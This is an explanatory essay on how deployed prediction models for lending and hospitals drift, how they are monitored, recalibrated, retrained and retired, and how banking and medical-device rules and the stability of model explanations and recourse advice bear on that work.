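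A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The loan model refuses everyone with both high debt and late payments, so if their true risk fell from 0.34 to 0.15, the lender's records would not show it. Even very large datasets have this gap. For example, all 1,347,681 loans in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) are ones that a lender granted.

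Missing outcomes can also make a sound model look worse. If the lender had lent to all 100 applicants before adopting the model, it would have measured an AUC of 0.65. Once it starts refusing the 15 riskiest, it can measure the AUC only among the other 85, where it is 0.57 because the easiest cases to tell apart are gone.

A lender could fill the gap by approving a few of these applicants at random, but it would expect about a third of them to default. It could also look at how refused applicants repaid other lenders. But those who managed to borrow elsewhere are probably better risks than the rest.

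### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of a deployed hospital model is mainly a case of poor transfer to a new hospital. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals, sold a sepsis-warning model that hundreds of hospitals adopted. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019.

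The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the sepsis prediction model sent alerts for nearly one in five patients, and that only 12% of those patients had sepsis. The model also missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*.

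Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed the way Epic had defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. Epic objected that the researchers had used a different definition, hadn't adjusted the model to their own patients and had ignored two other published studies. Singh agreed that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but thought its definition was of little use to hospitals or patients.

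Later results support Singh's explanation. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) cites a study in which the model's AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the analysis included only predictions made before any sign that doctors were planning treatment. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

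None of this shows that the model deteriorated, though two other studies come closer to showing it. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, and the total number of alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. But the remaining patients were sicker, and the study didn't measure accuracy, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct.

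In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) did find a large decline. They trained a neural network on public hospital data, using the features Epic used, and its AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade. The network was their reconstruction, and Epic's own model was a simpler kind of regression. Only some of the models they built declined.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses decision trees, can be trained on a hospital's own patients, and adopts the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems, compared with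 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within the next 12 hours.

Feedback from alerts could have inflated the new version's results, because the researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, which an alert may prompt them to do. But the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after the new version arrived, and the old one had already been sending alerts, so the effect was probably small. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

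### How much do models decline?

The widely quoted figure that 91% of models get worse with time comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, by Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022). They combined four types of model with 32 datasets and simulated 20,000 deployments for each of the 128 combinations. In each one, they trained the model on a year of data, tested it after a random delay, and divided its new error by its error at the start. Some combinations worsened gradually, while others were stable for a long time and then failed abruptly. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year, but a linear model remained accurate.

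The 91% figure is weak evidence about models used in banks or hospitals, though. Vela and colleagues tested models that predicted weather, flight delays, waiting times for medical examinations and the next day's price of 11 stocks, and none of these models were deployed. The figure also doesn't separate small declines from large ones. They argue that ageing is distinct from drift, partly because they chose data without abrupt changes. But slow growth can also cause failures. A model built from decision trees can't predict a share price much above the highest in its training data, so it will fail if the price climbs steadily for two years.

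Studies of deployed models find smaller and more varied changes. The US Veterans Health Administration uses a model to score more than five million veterans on their risk of being hospitalised or dying within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied this model to patients from 2016 to 2020 in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*. Among the 10% of patients with the highest scores, the share who were hospitalised or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, while the AUC remained stable.

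Most of that fall in the proportion of correct flags occurred because the outcome became rarer. The pandemic reduced hospital admissions, and the overall frequency of the outcome dropped from 3.8% to 3.0%, or by about a fifth. The model always flags the top 10%, and it caught nearly the same share of all cases (48%) in both years, so the proportion of correct flags also had to fall by about a fifth. Kolla and colleagues found no significant decline before the pandemic.

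Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four models at one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed them.

| Model predicts | AUC before use | First six months | Later | Calibration slope before use | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
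| A diagnosis, from laboratory data | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Bad outcomes, from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In the first two models, calibration clearly worsened before discrimination did. The scan model fits this pattern less well because its AUC also fell early. Worsening calibration was much more closely associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in patient demographics. Some laboratory results, for example, weren't ready when the model ran. Hospitals can count missing inputs immediately, whereas confirmed diagnoses took two to eight weeks to arrive. Feedback may also explain part of the decline. Ward staff saw the first model's warnings, and if the staff then prevented some transfers to intensive care, the model's predictions would look wrong.

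Interpretable models also get worse after deployment. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* tested a boosted additive model, which has one readable curve per feature, that predicts severe tooth loss from survey answers. Between 2016 and 2024 its AUC fell only from 0.864 to 0.850, but by 2024 there were 21% fewer cases than it predicted. Reading the curves would not have revealed this, because they contain no information about what happened after 2016.

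The evidence on credit is thinner. The credit-scoring company FICO reports that the odds of repayment at a given score shifted during and after the pandemic, but the score still separated good borrowers from bad ones. FICO sells the score, but its account matches the hospital results. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), by contrast, an unchanged fraud model got worse at detecting fraud. Its F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Fraud also became rarer, which by itself lowers F1, but the fraud rate fell only from 3.49% to 3.13% during the steepest part of the decline.

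Some models hardly decline. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* trained a separate model on each year of records from Hong Kong's public hospitals from 2008 to 2017, and tested them all on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data still had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.878 for the 2017 model and 0.881 for the 2013 model, which did best.

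## How are deployed models corrected, changed and retired?

Suppose the lender's monitoring shows that borrowers with high debt and no late payments are defaulting more often than the loan model predicted. The lender has 400 such borrowers whose loans have run long enough to judge. The model predicted that 72 of them (18%) would default, but 100 (25%) did. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times, so the monitoring software alerts the model's owner, the person at the lender who is responsible for it. The owner should check the data first, because errors there, rather than in the model, may explain the gap.

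### A broken feed or a real change

Suppose the credit bureau changed the format of its late-payment reports, and the lender's software now reads some late payments as "none". Some people with both high debt and late payments would then appear to have only high debt. If 175 of the 400 borrowers had really paid late, 34% of them would default, along with 18% of the other 225. The total would be 100 defaults, the same number the lender would see if high debt had become riskier.

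If retrained on these records, the model would learn that high debt alone means a 25% risk, and the lender would start refusing people whose true risk is still 18%. The right repair is to fix the feed and rescore everyone it affected.

The owner can tell the two cases apart by comparing a sample of the model's stored inputs with the bureau's original reports. The owner can also check whether the share of applicants with late payments fell suddenly. A drop on the day of a software update points to a fault, since people's payment habits rarely change overnight.

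If the records are right, the next step is to find out whose risk has changed. If the lender's other borrowers still default as often as predicted, and interest rates rose sharply during the same months, the likely cause is that people with high debt are struggling with their repayments. The lender can't check this for applicants with both problems, because it refuses all of them.

### Limiting the damage

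Applications keep arriving while the owner investigates, so the lender can limit the model's use in the meantime, for example by sending everyone with high debt to a loan officer. Or it can apply an overlay, a manual adjustment to the model's output that doesn't change the model. Adding 0.07 to the score of applicants with only high debt raises it from 0.18 to 0.25, above the 0.20 cut-off. The lender would then refuse them all, although 75 in every 100 would have repaid. Loan officers could identify some of those 75, but they cost more and take longer than an overlay.

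In *PS6/23*, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, accepts such adjustments as an important risk management tool. In its 2023 supervisory statement, *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23), the PRA also wants someone independent to review them. Staff can easily forget an overlay. If the lender later retrains the model and leaves the overlay on, the same applicants will score 0.32, because the lender has corrected for their debt twice.

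### Recalibrate, retrain or rebuild

| What the investigation finds | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The feed is dropping late payments | Fix the feed and rescore the people affected |
| The trouble began with the latest version of the model | Go back to the previous version |
| Everyone's odds of default have risen by about the same factor | Recalibrate |
| High debt has become riskier, and other risks are unchanged | Retrain on newer loans |
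| Only debt with a variable interest rate has become riskier | Build a new model that uses the type of debt |

Recalibration rescales a model's scores without changing their order. It needs fewer new outcomes than retraining, and it would suit the emergency department where flu doubled and every patient's odds rose by the same factor. It would be a mistake for the lender, because the odds rose by a factor of about 1.5 for applicants with only high debt, but not for everyone. If the lender raised everyone's odds that much, the predicted risk for applicants with only late payments would go from 0.16 to 0.22, and the lender would refuse some of them even though their risk hasn't changed.

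Retraining keeps the model's design and fits it to newer records. It can correct the estimated effect of debt, but the lender has no recent outcomes for applicants with both problems, so their score has to be based on older loans or an assumption. Retraining also can't find a pattern that the features don't capture. If only variable-rate debt has become riskier, a model whose only information about debt is whether it is high will assign the same average risk to everyone with high debt.

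The Federal Reserve lists similar remedies in its 2026 guidance but leaves the choice between them to each bank's own policy.

### Running the new model beside the old one

A retrained model needs a new review. OSFI, Canada's financial supervisor, expects one after any change to a model's algorithm, parameters or supporting systems, and after a significant change in the data. Some models update themselves continuously, so they would need a new review every day. For these, OSFI tells institutions to set their own criteria for when a model has materially changed.

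The lender can then run the new model in shadow mode, where it scores every application but the old model still makes the decisions. Suppose 150 of the next 1,000 applicants have only high debt and another 150 have both problems. The old model, without the overlay, refuses 150 people and the new one would refuse 300. The lender sees this difference immediately, but learns which model is right only later, from whether the 150 people approved only by the old model repay their loans. If the new model instead approved more people than the old one, the lender would learn nothing about whether the extra applicants repay until it lent to some of them.

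In hospitals, shadow mode also keeps the new model's warnings from changing the outcomes that researchers use to judge it, because clinicians can't act on warnings they can't see.

After the shadow trial, the lender might let the new model decide a random 5% of applications, then 25%, then all of them, with limits set beforehand for when to stop. It also needs to be able to switch back, which means keeping the old model and the software that prepares its inputs in working order. That software may no longer match the bureau's format. If the lender does switch back, it should use the old model with its overlay, since the old model alone is known to underestimate the risk of high debt.

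### Records and retirement

Suppose someone refused credit in March complains in September, and the file shows a score of 0.25. The old model with the overlay and the retrained model both give that score to a person with only high debt. To know which one made the decision, the lender must have logged the model's version, the inputs as they stood that day, any manual adjustment and the cut-off for each case.

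An inventory holds the same kind of information about the models themselves. For every model that poses more than negligible risk, OSFI wants an institution to record:

- the owner, developer, reviewer and approver
- the version and the date it went into use
- the data sources, and any other models it depends on
- the approved uses and known limits
- the monitoring status, and the dates of the last and next reviews

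An owner who gets an alert can use this to see who has to approve a fix and what else it might break. The lender's collections team, for instance, may use the same score to decide which borrowers to call first.

Those connections also make models hard to retire. OSFI wants institutions to warn everyone affected, work out what to do about any model they bought from a supplier, and watch for effects on other systems afterwards. For example, if a replacement model gives higher scores, a collections team that calls everyone with a score above 0.20 would have more calls to make. In the UK, the PRA expects banks to keep retired models in their inventories. Old versions can stay in use for years after a replacement comes out, as Epic's original sepsis model did.

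### The new American guidance

Until April 2026, the main US guidance on these tasks was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, then replaced it with SR 26-2. They expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though smaller banks with unusually complex or widespread models may also need it.

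The Federal Reserve ties the amount of work on a model to the model's importance, which depends on its purpose and on how much business relies on it. A bank may only need to list an unimportant model and watch for signs that it is becoming important. Simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical basis don't count as models. The guidance could therefore cover a rule that software learned from past loans but not a nearly identical rule that a credit manager wrote from experience.

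Validators should examine a model's design and compare its predictions with real outcomes. They don't always have to assess the theory behind the design, since the agencies accept that interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical. This suits opaque credit models made of thousands of decision trees, which no one could derive from a theory. But the agencies don't specify which measures they mean or what result would be good enough. A chart of SHAP values could count, although such values can fail to show how a model responds to a change in debt. Comparing the opaque model with a readable one would at least show how much more accurate the opaque model is.

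The same principles apply to a supplier's model, even if the supplier keeps its code and data secret. The bank should still understand the model's design, development data and performance, and check its results against outcomes. A lender could have run the whole investigation of the 400 borrowers without seeing the supplier's code, but it would probably need the supplier's help to retrain the model.

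SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI or agentic AI, which carries out tasks, because the agencies consider both too new and fast-changing. Banks are supposed to rely on their general risk management for these. In OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the agencies said they would soon ask the public for information about banks' use of AI. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework, mainly for generative and agentic systems. It covers fallback arrangements, changes and retirement, but creates no enforceable requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current name for all AI.)

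The most disputed part of SR 26-2 is a statement that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". Under a footnote, regulators may still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or to operate in an unsafe or unsound way. An examiner therefore can't criticise the lender merely for skipping a validation that the guidance describes, but could act if the lender ignored its alert for a year and made enough bad loans to endanger itself.

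### Is lighter guidance better?

The main argument for the change is that uniform rules waste effort. A validator who spends a month each year on a model that sorts mail has less time for the model that decides loans. The OCC had already told small banks in 2025 that the old guidance didn't require them to validate models every year. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have tools for checking AI without new rules.

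Critics think the agencies have left banks too much to work out. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes this complaint mainly about agentic AI. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has objected more broadly to recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, because the policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

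The promise not to criticize banks for ignoring the guidance could also weaken their validators. A validator who wants to retire a profitable model has to persuade managers who would lose money by it, and warning them that the examiner would object used to be a strong argument. The guidance still says validators should have the standing to get changes made, but a bank that ignores this advice now risks less.

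Examiners were nonetheless asking about AI in routine examinations by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that regulators were increasing their scrutiny of AI. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes the list of questions and documents that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have for examining AI. A bank could therefore face detailed questions about its models from examiners who can't fault it simply for departing from SR 26-2. It is too early to tell whether banks will maintain their models less carefully as a result.

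### Canada, the UK and the EU

| | US: SR 26-2 | Canada: E-23 | UK: SS1/23 | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | April 2026 | May 2027 | May 2024 | December 2027 for credit models |
| Covers | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | All federally regulated banks and insurers | Banks that may use their own models to calculate capital | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems |
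| If a model gets worse | The bank considers adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding it | Crossing a set limit triggers a review | The bank follows set procedures for limiting the risk | The deployer tells the provider about risks and suspends use |

Canada's guideline is more specific than SR 26-2 about what should happen after an alert. Institutions must define in advance what counts as a breach, who is told about it, and what they will do if a model deteriorates, fails or becomes unavailable. Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025) warns that many AI vendors may not yet have the validation and reporting that their customers will need. The problem probably extends beyond Canada, since a third of the AI uses in the Bank of England's 2024 survey came from third parties.

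The UK puts more weight on personal responsibility. Banks must make a named senior manager accountable for how they manage models. They must also assess themselves against SS1/23 at least once a year and report the results to the board. The PRA also treats a model as riskier if its output is hard to predict from its input, which is close to the prediction test of understanding. SS1/23 doesn't cover insurers. In a letter to ministers, Breeden and Woods (2026), two deputy governors of the Bank of England, said the PRA planned to build on its principles during 2026. They also reported that most firms at the PRA's recent meetings saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI, though firms have an interest in saying so.

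The AI Act, unlike the other three, is binding law, enforced with fines. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 26, deployers must monitor a system according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, so a provider may notice a fault across 50 lenders that each lender would attribute to chance.

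Under the Act, banks count as meeting the monitoring duty if they follow the EU's existing rules on internal governance. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for lending. It would barely cover an applicant who is refused in March and complains in September, and a loan can take years to default.

### Changes approved in advance

A company that sells an AI medical device in the United States may need a new authorisation from the FDA for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If every retraining needed one, the company would have a reason not to update an ageing model. Congress therefore wrote the predetermined change control plan into law in 2022. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the company can later make the changes in the plan without applying again.

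The plan has three parts. The company describes the changes it expects to make, sets out how it will collect data, retrain and test the model, and release each change, and assesses the benefits and risks. The second part includes the test results a new version must achieve, so the company has to choose its pass mark before it knows how well the new version does.

The FDA had accepted such a plan before the law changed. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps staff take ultrasound images of the heart, with a plan for future modifications. The agency has also published a hypothetical example of software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. Under the plan in that example, the company may retrain the software to reduce false alarms, as long as it still catches as many real cases. But the company would have to apply again if it wanted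 to sell a retrained version for predicting instability before it begins.

Similarly, under the AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after sale don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them in its original assessment.

A plan like this is only as good as its tests, so somebody still has to check what the model has learned. Suppose a manufacturer had permission to retrain a pneumonia model every year, provided its AUC didn't fall. Each new version would learn again that asthma lowers the risk of death, and each would pass, because the test patients with asthma would also have received intensive care.

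### What organisations do in practice

Many hospitals use models they have never tested on their own patients. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. Of the 65% that used predictive models, 61% had checked them for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had checked them for bias. Hospitals may test more now, but the survey asked whether they had evaluated their models, and one check at installation wouldn't reveal later drift, such as the worsening calibration that Kopanitsa found.

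*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI medical devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them had been recalled a total of 182 times, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that many of the faults were there from the start. Recalls are much less likely to reveal gradual decline, because a company has to notice a problem before it can recall a device, and a model that slowly becomes less accurate keeps producing plausible scores.

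There is less public information about banks and insurers. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* in October 2026. Lawyers expect it to take action over failings it found in more than 200 firms' use of AI, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*.

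## Do explanations remain true when the model changes?

When a lender retrains a model, every explanation it has already sent describes a version it no longer uses. Those explanations may still be true of the old decisions, but problems arise when an applicant relies on one for a new application or the lender tries to check one using the new model.

Suppose the lender retrains the original loan model on newer records, with these results:

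| High debt | Late payments | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Yes | No | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| No | Yes | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.34 | 0.34 |

An applicant with both problems still scores 0.34, and the lender still refuses them. But debt's Shapley share, measured against an applicant with neither problem, falls from 0.13 to 0.09, and the share for late payments rises from 0.11 to 0.15. The main reason for the refusal is now late payments, although the applicant, the score and the decision are the same.

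Suppose the applicant paid off their debt because of the old model's explanation. The old model would have scored them 0.16, and the lender would have approved them. The new model scores them 0.21, just above the 0.20 cut-off, so the lender refuses them again.

### Equally good models, different reasons

This can happen even if borrowers behave as before. Suppose the true default rate is 18.5% for people with only late payments and 16.5% for people with only high debt. In records of 200 borrowers from the first group and 300 from the second, the lender should expect about 37 and 50 defaults, but either number could easily be five or six higher or lower by chance. The old model predicts 32 and 54 defaults, and the new model predicts 42 and 45. Both models' predicted rates are off by 2.5 percentage points for late payments and 1.5 for debt, so the lender has no statistical reason to prefer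 either model. Yet the choice between them decides the outcome for everyone with only late payments, who make up 10% of applicants.

The Rashomon effect in machine learning is named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three forms of it: many models can be about equally accurate, such models can make different predictions about the same case, and they can make the same prediction using different features. The researchers trained neural networks in batches of 100 on the same data, changing only random elements of the training, such as the networks' starting values. Of these elements, the starting values generally led to the least agreement about which features mattered most when the data came in tables. But having more good models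 to choose from didn't necessarily mean that they disagreed more.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a similar test with 50 models trained on the same data and differing only in their random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. For 23% of feature pairs, the order of importance was unstable across the models.

Switching to a different type of model can change explanations more than retraining does. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP feature rankings of models that made the same prediction, using 24 datasets. In 35.4% of comparisons, the rankings differed substantially (a rank correlation below 0.5). Rankings mostly agreed between models of the same type but often differed between decision trees and linear models, partly because linear models can't represent interactions. However, the models only had to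 agree on a yes-or-no answer, so one might have given an applicant a score of 0.21 and the other 0.60.

Each explanation can still be true of its own model, as US credit law requires. But an applicant who learns that late payments were the main reason will probably not guess that training the model with another random seed might have made debt the main reason instead. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) points out that applicants may also have grounds to question whether a decision was fair if an equally accurate model would have approved them.

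*Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) proposes combining several models, so that the explanation depends less on chance variation in any one training run. The lender then has more models to validate and store. The lender can also measure how much explanations change before releasing a new version. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) defines a score based on how far the attributions for the same case move between successive versions. In the loan example, each share moves by 0.04, which is enough to reverse their order.

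Old explanations may be partly right about a new model. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* used a deletion test on payment fraud, replacing each explanation's top five features with typical values. Replacing the old model's top five changed a retrained model's score 72% to 77% as much as replacing the retrained model's own top five, and this gap didn't grow over time. It also changed the score about 14 times as much as replacing five random features. But even replacing the retrained model's own top five, out of 376 features, changed its score by only about 4%, so neither list accounted for much of the score. The test used a single dataset and explanation method.

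### Advice that stops working

In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) measured how often advice fails after a model is updated. They trained a model on one set of data and generated counterfactual advice for the people it turned down. They then trained the same type of model on a newer or different set, and counted how many of those people the new model would turn down even if they followed the advice.

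The failure rate ranged from 0% to 100%, and no type of model had a low rate on every dataset. With models trained on the original and corrected versions of German Credit, 4% or 8% of the advice failed for logistic regression, depending on the method that generated it, and about 36% failed for random forests, which average many decision trees. With bail records from 1978 and 1980, almost all the advice failed for logistic regression, but less than 1% failed for boosted trees. On school records, at least 30% of the advice failed, but the first model was trained on data from Jordan and the second on data from Kuwait, which is more like moving a model to a new country than updating it.

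Rawal and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that advice to make smaller changes is more likely to fail. A program that searches for the smallest change will usually leave the applicant barely past the cut-off. In the loan example, paying off the debt left a margin of 0.04, and retraining moved the score by 0.05.

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore search for advice that would survive a range of updates. In simplified form, their method solves this problem:

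minimise the distance between x and x′, such that f′(x′) < 0.20 for every plausible new model f′

Here x is the applicant, x′ is the applicant after the change, and a plausible new model is one whose parameters are close to the current model's. Upadhyay and colleagues tested the method on 2,102 small-business loans made in California between 1989 and 2012. With logistic regression, 98% of the method's advice still worked after the update, compared with 31% and 16% for two earlier methods.

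Robust advice can be much harder to follow. If any score in the loan table might rise by 0.05, the applicant can be sure of approval only by fixing both problems, and they can't undo the late payments. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) criticises Upadhyay and colleagues' method for this reason. In the paper's experiments, people would have had to change at least half of their features to follow the method's advice. With a neural network, the average change could be larger than the difference between the two most dissimilar people in the data.

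A newer comparison, *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026), reports better results for the method. It used the home loan data from FICO's 2018 contest, among other datasets. Kostrzewa and Zięba trained five neural networks and made 200 altered versions of each, for example by resampling the training records or changing the network's size. The table shows what share of the advice worked both before and after the model changed. Distance is the average change per feature, relative to how much that feature usually varies.

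| Method | How it finds advice | Advice that worked | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | Looks for a small change | 52% | 0.44 |
| Upadhyay and colleagues | Guards against the worst plausible update | 86% | 0.48 |
| APΔS | Tests against small random changes to the parameters | 94% | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE | Tests against 32 retrained models | 98% | 0.92 |
| RobX, strict setting | Moves towards a past case with a secure approval | 100% | 1.37 |

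APΔS looks like the best choice here, although only 53% of its advice worked on the breast cancer data. RobX was reliable on all four datasets, but on the home loan data it suggested changes about three times as large as those from Wachter and colleagues' method.

Across the datasets, even the most disruptive kind of update changed only about 5% of the networks' predictions on average. Nearly half of the simplest advice still failed on the home loans, because it puts people close to the cut-off, where a small change in the model is most likely to change the decision. A lender that checks only how many decisions an update changes could easily miss these failures. Kostrzewa and Zięba drew their training and update records at random from the same datasets, so a real change in the economy could invalidate more advice than they measured.

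The lender could instead honour its original advice. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) reports the argument that an applicant who makes the recommended changes should get the loan even if the model has since changed. Approving the applicant who paid off the debt would cost the lender little, since a risk of 0.21 is barely above the cut-off, but it would cost more if the risk had really risen to 0.35. A lender could limit its exposure by putting an expiry date on the advice, as it might on a quoted interest rate.

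### Reproducing an old explanation

Suppose the refused applicant appeals six months later, after the lender has retrained the model. The refusal letter gave debt as the main reason. If an employee runs the explanation software on the current model, the software lists late payments as the main reason, and the lender appears to have given a false one.

Going back to the old model may not be enough to reproduce an explanation. Suppose the lender had compared the applicant with the average applicant, using shares among all applicants to fill in missing features. Debt then ranked above late payments, 0.096 to 0.090. Suppose also that a recession has since raised the proportion of applicants with high debt from 30% to 50%, and with late payments from 25% to 35%. Using the same model, applicant and method, but with current applicants as the reference, the calculation now gives 0.070 for debt and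 0.084 for late payments, which reverses their order.

Random sampling can also change an explanation. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times for each applicant on the same model, drawing 100 reference records at random each time. With a neural network and a large credit dataset, the leading feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. Results on German Credit were much steadier, with the usual leading feature coming first in about 96% of runs. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that a larger reference set made explanations steadier. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, summarising the reference records into a few typical cases also made the results steadier, but moved them further from those based on the full data.

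To reproduce an explanation on appeal, a lender therefore needs more than the model version and inputs it logs for every decision. It also has to keep:

- the reference records themselves, or a fixed copy that many explanations share
- the explanation method and its settings, including the scale, the number of samples and any grouping of features
- the random seed and the version of the explanation software
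- the original attributions and the letter

Fixing the seed alone can't guarantee the same answer. Hwang and colleagues found that one of the seed settings in Kernel SHAP had no effect in their tests, so they couldn't control all of the randomness. The lender should therefore store the original attributions as well as the means to recalculate them. The stored copy is evidence of what the lender told the applicant, and a new calculation can test whether it was right. A lender with a tree model can avoid the sampling problem by using Tree SHAP, but it still needs the old model and any reference records from the original calculation.

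### Attributions as an early warning

Lenders can also use attributions to monitor the model. Monitoring software calculates them for every applicant, averages their sizes for each feature, and compares the averages with those from training. This doesn't require loan outcomes, so the software can raise an alert long before any loan could default.

The next table shows how many percentage points each feature adds, on average, to the predicted chance of default when the lender compares every applicant with someone who has neither problem.

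| Situation | High debt | Late payments |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | 3.15 | 2.25 |
| A broken feed reads every late payment as "none" | 2.40 | 0 |
| The lender switches to the retrained model | 2.10 | 3.35 |
| A recession brings more applicants with problems, but the old model's predictions stay correct | 5.25 | 3.35 |
| People with only high debt start defaulting 25% of the time instead of 18% | 3.15 | 2.25 |

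Attributions immediately reveal both the broken feed and the retrained model's greater reliance on late payments, even though retraining only moves the average prediction from 15.4% to 15.45%. Counting late payments would also reveal the broken feed, but a model with hundreds of features may have dozens drifting at any time, and attributions help engineers find the ones that affect its output. Some of the data scientists Bhatt and colleagues interviewed wanted to use attributions this way.

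Amazon and Google sell such monitoring. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes a score that compares the order of the features in live data and in training, where 1 means the order is the same. Amazon presents the score as an early signal that accuracy may be falling. A score based only on order would miss the broken feed in the loan example, because debt comes first both before and after the fault. Evidence from deployments is scarce, so it is hard to say how often these alerts lead a bank or hospital to a real fault.

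If the lender monitored the averages themselves, the recession would cause a false alarm, as it would with the PSI. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) warns that expecting worse performance whenever an important feature shifts can be misleading, because the model may still perform well.

The case in the last row is more dangerous because it triggers no alert. The software calculates attributions from the inputs and the model, and neither has changed. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) found that changes in attributions can be more informative than changes in inputs or predictions, but it also states that its method can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The lender would keep approving people with a 25% risk of default, with the same explanations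 as before, until enough of them had defaulted to reveal the problem.

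## What changes when the model is a large language model?

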